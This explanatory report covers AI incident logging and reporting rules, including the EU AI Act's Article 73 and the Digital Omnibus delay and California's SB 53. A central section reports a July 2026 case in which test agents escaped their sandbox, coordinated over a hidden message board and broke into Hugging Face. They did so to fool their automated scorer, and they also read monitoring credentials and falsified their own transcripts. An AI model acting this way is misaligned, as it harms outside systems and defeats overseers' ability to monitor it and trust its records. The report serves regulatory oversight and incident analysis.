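The ISO/IEC draft also warns that logging costs money and can slow a system down. The cost depends mostly on the type of data. Half a million job applications at 10 kilobytes each take up 5 gigabytes, which cost about 10 cents a month to store at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte. A camera that records 4 megabits per second produces 43 gigabytes a day and 7.9 terabytes in six months, which cost about $160 a month to store once the archive is full. A city with 1,000 cameras would pay about $160,000 a month. Keeping only the images that led to a match is far cheaper, since fifty a day at 100 kilobytes each add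 up to less than 1 gigabyte in six months. Cost is therefore a good reason to avoid storing all video, but not to leave details out of logs of text and scores.

### The requirements that logs help to check

Logging is one of several minimum requirements in Articles 9 to 15. According to the Digital Omnibus, they address risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and attacks by outsiders. The hiring tool shows how logs can help to check whether a provider has met them:

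| Article | What the provider must do | What the hiring tool's log could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, test the system before sale and repeat the process throughout its life | Rejections concentrated in one age group |
| 10, data | Use relevant and representative data, with as few errors as possible, and look for bias | Applicants who differ from those in the test data |
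| 11 and 13, documentation | Describe the system for authorities and explain it to deployers | A software version that the documents do not cover |
| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Recruiters who never open a rejected application |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declare the system's accuracy, and make it cope with errors and resist attacks | A jump in zero scores after an update |

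The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy (Article 15) but sets no numerical minimum. The provider declares in the instructions what the system achieves. Logs can show whether performance has changed since then, but they cannot always show whether the system was right. For example, the retail chain never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so it cannot count the good candidates the program turned away.

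Logs are useful only if someone reads them, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale according to a plan. The Omnibus dropped an earlier idea of a compulsory template for that plan, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for hiring tools, credit scoring and biometric identification were due to apply. It postponed those rules by 16 months and the rules for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027, by a year. It also exempts industrial machinery from the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

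Legislators said the delay was needed because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities responsible for the Act. They argued that without these standards and authorities, compliance would cost far more than expected and countries might interpret the rules differently. A vendor that built its logging system in 2026 might have had to rebuild it once the standards appeared. Banks, whose credit-scoring systems are high-risk, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

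The standards were very late. According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested them from CEN and its sister body CENELEC in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In July 2026 the drafts on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity were still in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. By October only one harmonised standard was out, on quality management.

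This is a weaker argument for delaying every logging duty. No company needs a standard to keep existing logs for six months, or to record the four items that Article 12 lists for biometric identification. Legislators could have let those duties start in August 2026 and postponed the rest, although some countries would have had no authority ready to enforce them.

The delay also exempts more systems, because the high-risk rules do not cover a type of system that was already on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that one lawful sale or first use is enough to qualify. A vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 can therefore go on selling identical copies without meeting the logging rules. Frequent updates will end the exemption for some software, but only if they count as significant changes. Under the 2024 Act, systems meant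 for public authorities, such as police face recognition, must comply by August 2030 even if they were already on the market.

The extra time may also be too short. If CEN keeps to its forecasts, providers will have about six months between the publication of the logging standards and 2 December 2027, and the Commission must still approve the standards within that time. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional, temporary measures to speed up the work. Faster drafting gives outsiders less time to influence rules that legislators left to private bodies. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how those bodies write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The new start dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so if the logging standards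 are delayed by another half year, providers will have to comply without them or persuade legislators to postpone the rules again.

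## Serious incident reports for high-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Legislators postponed the EU's logging rules but left this article's start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. The article now applies, but it probably won't bind any company until 2 December 2027.

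### Why the duty has no effect yet

Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date and lists the exceptions. In the final text of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the exception for high-risk systems covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27). Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the exception does not cover it. A briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also gives 2 August as the start date for every remaining provision that the Omnibus did not postpone.

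However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and legislators did postpone Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The Act's list of definitions, in force since February 2025, does not include "high-risk system". The vendor of a hiring tool can therefore argue that, legally, no system is high-risk yet.

Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion. It exempts systems already on the market from the whole Act except its outright bans, and therefore from Article 73. The exemption currently covers every hiring tool on sale in 2026.

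The Omnibus does not state this consequence explicitly. An authority could object that the Act's annexes already list the high-risk uses, but it would still have to reconcile that objection with Article 111(2). In practice, incident reporting therefore starts when logging does, in December 2027 or August 2028.

Few countries were ready to receive reports by late July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists five that had given the Commission a contact point by then (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) and three whose choice was still provisional.

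### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

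The harm must have happened, so providers do not have to report near misses.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, explains how the Commission interprets these terms. Malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. Harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital. Damage to property must make the property unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. This would exclude a blackout that ends after a few hours without lasting damage, but include the permanent loss of patient records.

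The Act does not require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious before it must be reported, but the Commission would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of some ethnic backgrounds. The Commission argues that without this limit, authorities would receive many reports that require no action.

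That is a reasonable concern, but the draft does not say how many people must be affected for the scale to count as large. The large-scale threshold also excludes individual cases, which may be the first sign of a systematic fault. Because the guidance does not bind the courts, a judge could decide that the Commission has added a condition that legislators left out.

The word "indirectly" matters because most high-risk systems advise a person who then makes the decision. Under the Commission's test, a malfunction causes harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. If a program misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, the program has indirectly caused the harm. The same is true if an employer reads only the applications that a biased tool has let through. The draft excludes harm from users' unexpected errors or from misuse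 the provider could not reasonably foresee. This gives providers an incentive to blame users, and the logs may be the only way to check such claims.

### How long the provider has

The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
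| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. One version of the definition requires the same operator to cause harm of the same kind in at least three countries at once. Under the draft guidance, the two-day limit applies only if the event is also a serious incident.

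These deadlines are the latest a provider may report. It must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link to its system.

Neither the Act nor the draft guidance defines when a provider is "aware". A customer's complaint might be enough, as it is under the American crash-reporting order, or the provider might first have to confirm that the harm occurred and that its system was involved. The Act also refers to the awareness of the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer". This probably means the deployer's knowledge counts only when the deployer has to file the report itself, but an authority could read it more strictly.

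A provider that does not know enough can file an incomplete report and complete it later. The draft recommends this when, for example, nobody can tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, so a provider could meet the first deadline with a nearly empty form and take months to complete it.

### Investigation and evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, which according to the draft means replying within 24 hours. It must inform them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes.

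Under the draft's broad interpretation, this ban covers updating the software of the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. Article 73 does not mention logs, and this interpretation partly fills that gap, although it would not clearly prevent routine deletion at the end of the storage period. The provider only has to inform the authority, without waiting for permission, so the ban need not delay an urgent repair by more than a few hours.

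The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report and immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body.

When the AI Office supervises a system in place of a national authority, the provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. For example, if an Irish company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model and the tool discriminates in Spain, the new rule requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not mention the Spanish one.

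National law determines the penalty for a late report to a national authority, because Article 73 is not among the provisions that carry the same maximum fine as the logging duties. The AI Office, however, may impose fines up to that maximum for a breach of any applicable provision.

### What the deployer must do

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. This duty is in Article 26, which legislators explicitly postponed.

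If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The draft would treat a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. A retail chain whose software vendor does not answer its emails over a weekend could therefore have to file the report and investigate a program whose code it cannot see.

### A hiring case from complaint to final report

Suppose that the vendor of the hiring tool first sells it in January 2028, so that the Act applies, and that the retail chain uses it in one country. The vendor ships the faulty update on 3 March. If everyone follows the rules and the draft guidance, the case might run like this:

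| Date in 2028 | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | A rejected applicant, aged 61, complains to the chain | Probably none, since one rejection is not "large scale" |
| 11 May | An analyst at the chain finds that the tool has rejected nearly everyone over 60 since 3 March | The chain has 24 hours to tell the vendor and the authority |
| 12 May | The vendor reads the analysis and sees that the rejections began with its update | A causal link is reasonably likely, so the vendor must report immediately |
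| 15 May | The vendor files an incomplete report | The authority informs the equality body and the Commission, and has until 22 May to take measures |
| 29 May | The vendor traces the zero scores to the date field | The vendor must tell the authority before it changes the code |
| 5 June | The vendor files the complete report, with a risk assessment and a description of the repair | No fixed deadline |

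The incident qualifies because EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment and the tool rejected many people. It still qualifies even though a recruiter could in theory have overruled the tool, because the harm can be indirect.

A cautious vendor would treat 26 May, 15 days after the analyst's discovery, as the deadline for the first report. If it waited to find the cause and filed on 5 June, it would be ten days late. If a complaint alone counted as awareness, the 15 days would have started on 20 April and ended on 5 May, before the analyst had found anything.

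The chain should stop using the tool on 11 May, which ends the harm without altering the evidence. The vendor should keep a copy of the faulty version before installing the repair, so that the authority can still test that version.

If chains in three countries had installed the same update, the case might be a widespread infringement, and the vendor would then have only two days to report it. This is uncertain because the infringement must harm a collective interest, and the draft's examples are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. But the draft defines a collective interest as one that a group of people share, which seems to include fair treatment of older applicants.

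The Commission has drafted a template for the report. It has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025).

### Overlap with other reporting duties

An AI failure can also be a medical incident, a cyberattack or a data breach, and EU law already requires reports of these. Article 73 contains two waivers to limit double reporting. One covers medical devices. The other covers systems that are high-risk because of their use, if their providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. In both cases the provider must still report breaches of fundamental rights, which the other laws mostly do not address. The draft applies the waivers as follows:

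| Other EU law | What companies report under it | What Article 73 still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device regulations | Serious incidents with devices | Breaches of fundamental rights only |
| NIS2 Directive (cybersecurity) | Significant incidents in essential and important sectors: a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later | Breaches of fundamental rights only, for AI in critical infrastructure |
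| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Significant disruptions of essential services, within 24 hours | The same |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (finance) | Major IT incidents at financial firms | Breaches of fundamental rights only, for credit scoring and for life and health insurance |
| GDPR | Personal data breaches, within 72 hours where feasible | Not settled |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in digital products | Not settled |

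If a program that reads medical scans misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports this under medical device law, not Article 73. Both have the same 15-, 10- and 2-day limits. If the program misses tumours mainly in patients of one ethnic group, the manufacturer may have to report under both laws. A bank whose credit-scoring system crashes reports an IT incident to its financial regulator, but systematic loan refusals in minority neighbourhoods fall under Article 73. The draft also gives the example of a power-grid system that cuts electricity mainly to poor areas because it uses a stand-in for household income.

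For infrastructure, the draft seems to waive more reporting than the Act does. The Act's waiver applies only if the provider has an equivalent duty. Under NIS2, the water company must report a failure at a waterworks, but the firm that sold it the AI system may have no such duty. The draft still limits Article 73 to fundamental rights for all safety-related AI in critical infrastructure. On that reading, the two-day deadline for infrastructure failures would hardly ever apply to the systems most likely to cause them. The draft also says that a failure reported under NIS2 can be a serious incident under the AI Act, which would have little point if the provider never had to report it.

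Neither waiver covers the hiring tool. Its age discrimination is not a personal data breach, so the GDPR would not require a breach report. If the tool leaked applicants' CVs, the chain would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, and it might also have to report under Article 73 if the leak seriously affected many people's rights. The Cyber Resilience Act could require another report if attackers exploited a flaw in the software. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Article 73 will not take effect in practice until more than a year after that date.

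Makers of AI for lifts and toys may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the laws specific to those products. Article 73 does not cover cars or aircraft. The draft lists machinery alongside lifts and toys, but the Omnibus has since exempted machinery. The Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law, and those rules will have to cover incident reporting.

### A draft without a final version

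The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft eight weeks late and accepted comments until 7 November, asking in particular for examples of overlap with other reporting duties. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission had not published one by late July 2026.

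While the consultation was open, another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), reported broad industry criticism that vague or undefined terms in the Act's definition made it hard to design reporting procedures. The draft resolves some of this, for instance with its list of health harms and its 24-hour limits, but it doesn't settle what "large scale" and "aware" mean. Parts of the draft are also unfinished. The example for medical devices is blank, and the sentence on when a provider must contact the private bodies that certify products breaks off after the word "if".

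## The OpenAI escape of July 2026 and the records it left

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days after the break-in to realise that its own models were responsible, although some of its staff had noticed related activity in May. The date on which OpenAI became "aware" of the incident, as reporting rules use the word, is therefore debatable. The logs are also questionable, because some of the agents had falsified theirs.

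### Warnings before the attack

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by exploiting that flaw. OpenAI used it to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and of an internal model that it never intended to release. Both ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. Most of the dates in this timeline come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

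| Date (2026) | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response did not know of the message board even in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
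| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | It took the service offline, revoked credentials, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | None, because nobody had noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | It asked Hugging Face the next day whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
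| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | It began to stop the test five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face, recognised the connection and went public on 21 July |
| 26 August | Outside investigators published their findings | It published its technical report on the same day |

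In late May, the team had seen agents exchange messages and access the internet, the two elements of the later attack. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research used the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create content on that platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

In June, responders knew which test was causing the trouble and let it run. By 5 July they had found a much more serious compromise, but they treated it as a security fault. They repaired the service, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and restarted the test. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. The repair also wiped the message board, but OpenAI still had the evidence because it had preserved the old service's storage.

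OpenAI described these failures slightly differently in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead of "could have".

A legal reporting deadline would depend heavily on which signal counted as awareness. If a law required a report within 15 days of awareness, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, if counted from 27 June, or on 4 August if counted from 20 July. The earlier date makes sense only if the law covers events that have not yet hurt anybody outside the company. The June findings would probably count as a control incident under the US federal guidance, but as at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

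An early report might not have prevented the attack, since the recipient would have had to understand it and act within days. But whoever wrote it would have had to describe the message board to someone outside the team running the test, and that alone might have alerted the people in charge of incident response to the board.

### Who found the breach

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the intrusion, which the company was the first to detect. An AI system that sorts its security alerts had picked up the attack earlier that week. Staff first tried to analyse the intruder's actions with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then used another model to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions, and reconstructed the sequence of events in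 hours. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

The log showed what the attacker had done but not who was running it. Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was a group of AI agents, but wrote that it did not know which model powered them.

OpenAI did not know that it held the missing half of the evidence. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The alert that started its investigation, on 19 July, came from a continuing attack on OpenAI's internal systems which, according to the company, played no part in the breach at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have received that alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the breach, because its records contained the name of an OpenAI server.

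The two companies made the connection by comparing credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this exchange from a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

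Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI acted slowly compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to shut down the test about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### How the public account changed

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. Both claims are defensible, but they omit that OpenAI had missed the breach for more than a week. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack.

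On 21 July, OpenAI called the more capable of its models a "pre-release model". A week later it said this was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The public learned at Black Hat that the trouble had begun in May. Willison's timeline of that talk does not mention any employee noticing the agents before the July outage. OpenAI described the late-May observation and the 27 June decision in its reports of 26 August, five weeks after its first statement.

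OpenAI wrote in July that the models had broken in to steal the test's solutions, but the outside investigators later found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags well before the attack, within hours of finding one another. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained a flag and to fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents would have passed without the break-in.

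Nobody could have put this in a report due within days. An early notice can give the dates, the systems involved and the people affected, but it may get the cause wrong, so a duty to update the notice matters as much as the first deadline. Under a rule like the EU's Article 73, which sets no date for the complete report, OpenAI's July explanation could have stayed on file for a long time without an update.

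Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. The investigators described them in general terms, saying that OpenAI told each agent to exploit only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Without the exact wording, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI could have written better instructions. Forlini also found OpenAI's 37-page report less technical than Hugging Face's own account from late July, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems.

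### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI invited METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, to examine what the agents had done. Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

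They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The internal model powered roughly 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

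Investigators could establish the motive from the agents' reasoning, but not from Hugging Face's log of actions. The reasoning also showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. With only a log of commands, investigators would have had to guess whether the agents had misunderstood their limits or disregarded them.

The researchers' findings depended heavily on which transcripts they received. On their first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The larger set changed their understanding considerably. For instance, they learned that "PHASEONE" in the messages was the name of one of the main organising agents, not a stage of a joint project as they had thought.

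To check for missing transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Still, most transcripts lacked some material, and some broke off early. The transcripts included only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them. The draft ISO/IEC logging standard only recommends timestamps, so a developer could follow it and still leave investigators without them.

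Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days. The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 of computing, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made errors that the researchers overlooked for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A public authority that demanded the same logs would face the same cost and difficulty in reviewing them.

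### Falsified records

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the researchers examined, contained false entries. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the false entries the researchers found were small tests of this kind and easy to recognise. The agents had developed the technique to deceive the automated scorer, and the researchers saw no agent planning to use it against human investigators. They could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications.

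The 7% comes from a sample of agents that had found the message board, where instructions for falsifying records were circulating. Most agents in the test never found the board, so the figure is not an estimate for OpenAI's transcripts in general. At least 20% of the agents in the sample considered tampering with their transcripts in some way.

OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with these findings. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a separate log that stayed intact, in which case investigators should have received that log too. Or perhaps OpenAI did not count small tests as attempts. Neither report settles the question, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before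 it came out.

The entries were already false when the system wrote them, which matters most for rules that treat logs as evidence. The usual safeguards, such as a hash chain, reveal whether anyone has changed an entry after it was written, so these entries would have passed the check. A law that only requires developers to store transcripts securely would preserve the false entries along with the true ones.

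Two things limited the damage in this case. The agents made little attempt to disguise their reasoning, so an agent that falsified an output usually described what it was doing in the same transcript. The steps it took to prepare the falsification also remained visible. Investigators cannot count on either in future, particularly if developers begin to penalise agents for what they write in their reasoning.

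A second record that the agent cannot reach is a more dependable check. Hugging Face's log was one such record, and by comparing it with OpenAI's files, the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same attack. Network traffic records could serve the same purpose within one company. However, Wijk and colleagues could not consult OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask the company for any further data.

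The transcripts are still good evidence of the overall course of events, which hundreds of them describe consistently and the message board confirms. They are weaker evidence of any single action. If a case depended on whether a particular agent had copied a particular file, OpenAI could argue that the transcript entry was false, and an authority with no other evidence would struggle to prove otherwise.

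### The dispute over independence

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material that the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models were involved
- what instructions the agents had received
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
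- whether they collaborated
- whether the nature of the test had contributed, a question that OpenAI asked to add

The researchers could not examine whether similar incidents had happened before, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation had worked. They also could not run the internal model, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

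OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed at most 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed part of one agent's name to protect the company's intellectual property. It also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and the researchers adopted some of them. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

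The day after publication, Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, argued that these arrangements were inadequate. They credited OpenAI with inviting outsiders and called the three researchers some of the most respected in their field, but objected that a company with a financial interest in the outcome had decided who would investigate and what they would see. Other critics denied that the report was independent at all, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse access to anyone who displeased it.

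Wijk and colleagues had addressed part of this criticism in their report. They took no payment apart from the free computing, and OpenAI twice invited them back when they complained of gaps in the data. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions. They still stand by their conclusions and consider the exercise an excellent precedent. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, agreed with the critics that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators voluntarily, which is also the argument for proposals to make such investigations mandatory.

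The restrictions matter less for the findings on what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, because the researchers had a large body of data, tested whether it was complete and published its weaknesses. But they had no mandate to examine the missed warnings, and OpenAI's own account is the only source for what its staff saw in late May, why the test continued after 27 June, and who knew what on 5 July. An authority would need these facts to decide when OpenAI became aware of the problem.

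### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the internal model's family, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family that the earlier shutdown had missed.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test environments and cut off high-risk experiments from the internet. Before July, it already had software that searched agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on this test. In the change most relevant to incident reporting, OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

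According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitor with this incident in mind, so the result is little evidence of how well it would work on agents that behave differently.

New rules also cover what happens after an alert. The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 27 June, before this rule existed, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must report to senior people, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may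 decide to stop or restart a test.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause, it strengthened its defences, tested them with attacks, and moved staff to security and safety work. When it published its reports on 26 August, some research was slowly resuming under the new controls. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test whether the safeguards worked.

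## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, where OpenAI is based, already had an incident reporting law when the company's models broke into Hugging Face. State officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. New York and Illinois had by then adopted the same definition of a reportable incident, but their laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

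California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came next, and legislators later brought it closer to the Californian text, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by requiring an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

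### Which developers the laws cover

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the full text of SB 53, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later rounds of training, so if a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

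Under SB 53, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a frontier model and fail to report a critical safety incident without facing a fine under the law.

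New York and Illinois use the same computation and revenue thresholds. New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains.

### Safety frameworks and summaries of internal risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

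- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces these risks. The law lists ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the security of its unreleased models, its response to critical safety incidents, and the danger that a model in internal use will circumvent oversight. The company decides how strict to be, but it must follow the framework once it has published it, and a breach carries the same maximum penalty as failing to report an incident. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, therefore describes the commitments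 as legally binding. This gives companies a reason to promise little. They can also weaken a framework later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to detailed rules. The state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose what they do, and government bodies check the companies' claims. But SB 53 provides few means of checking them. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives documents and reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or demand its logs. The law also does not require developers to keep logs.

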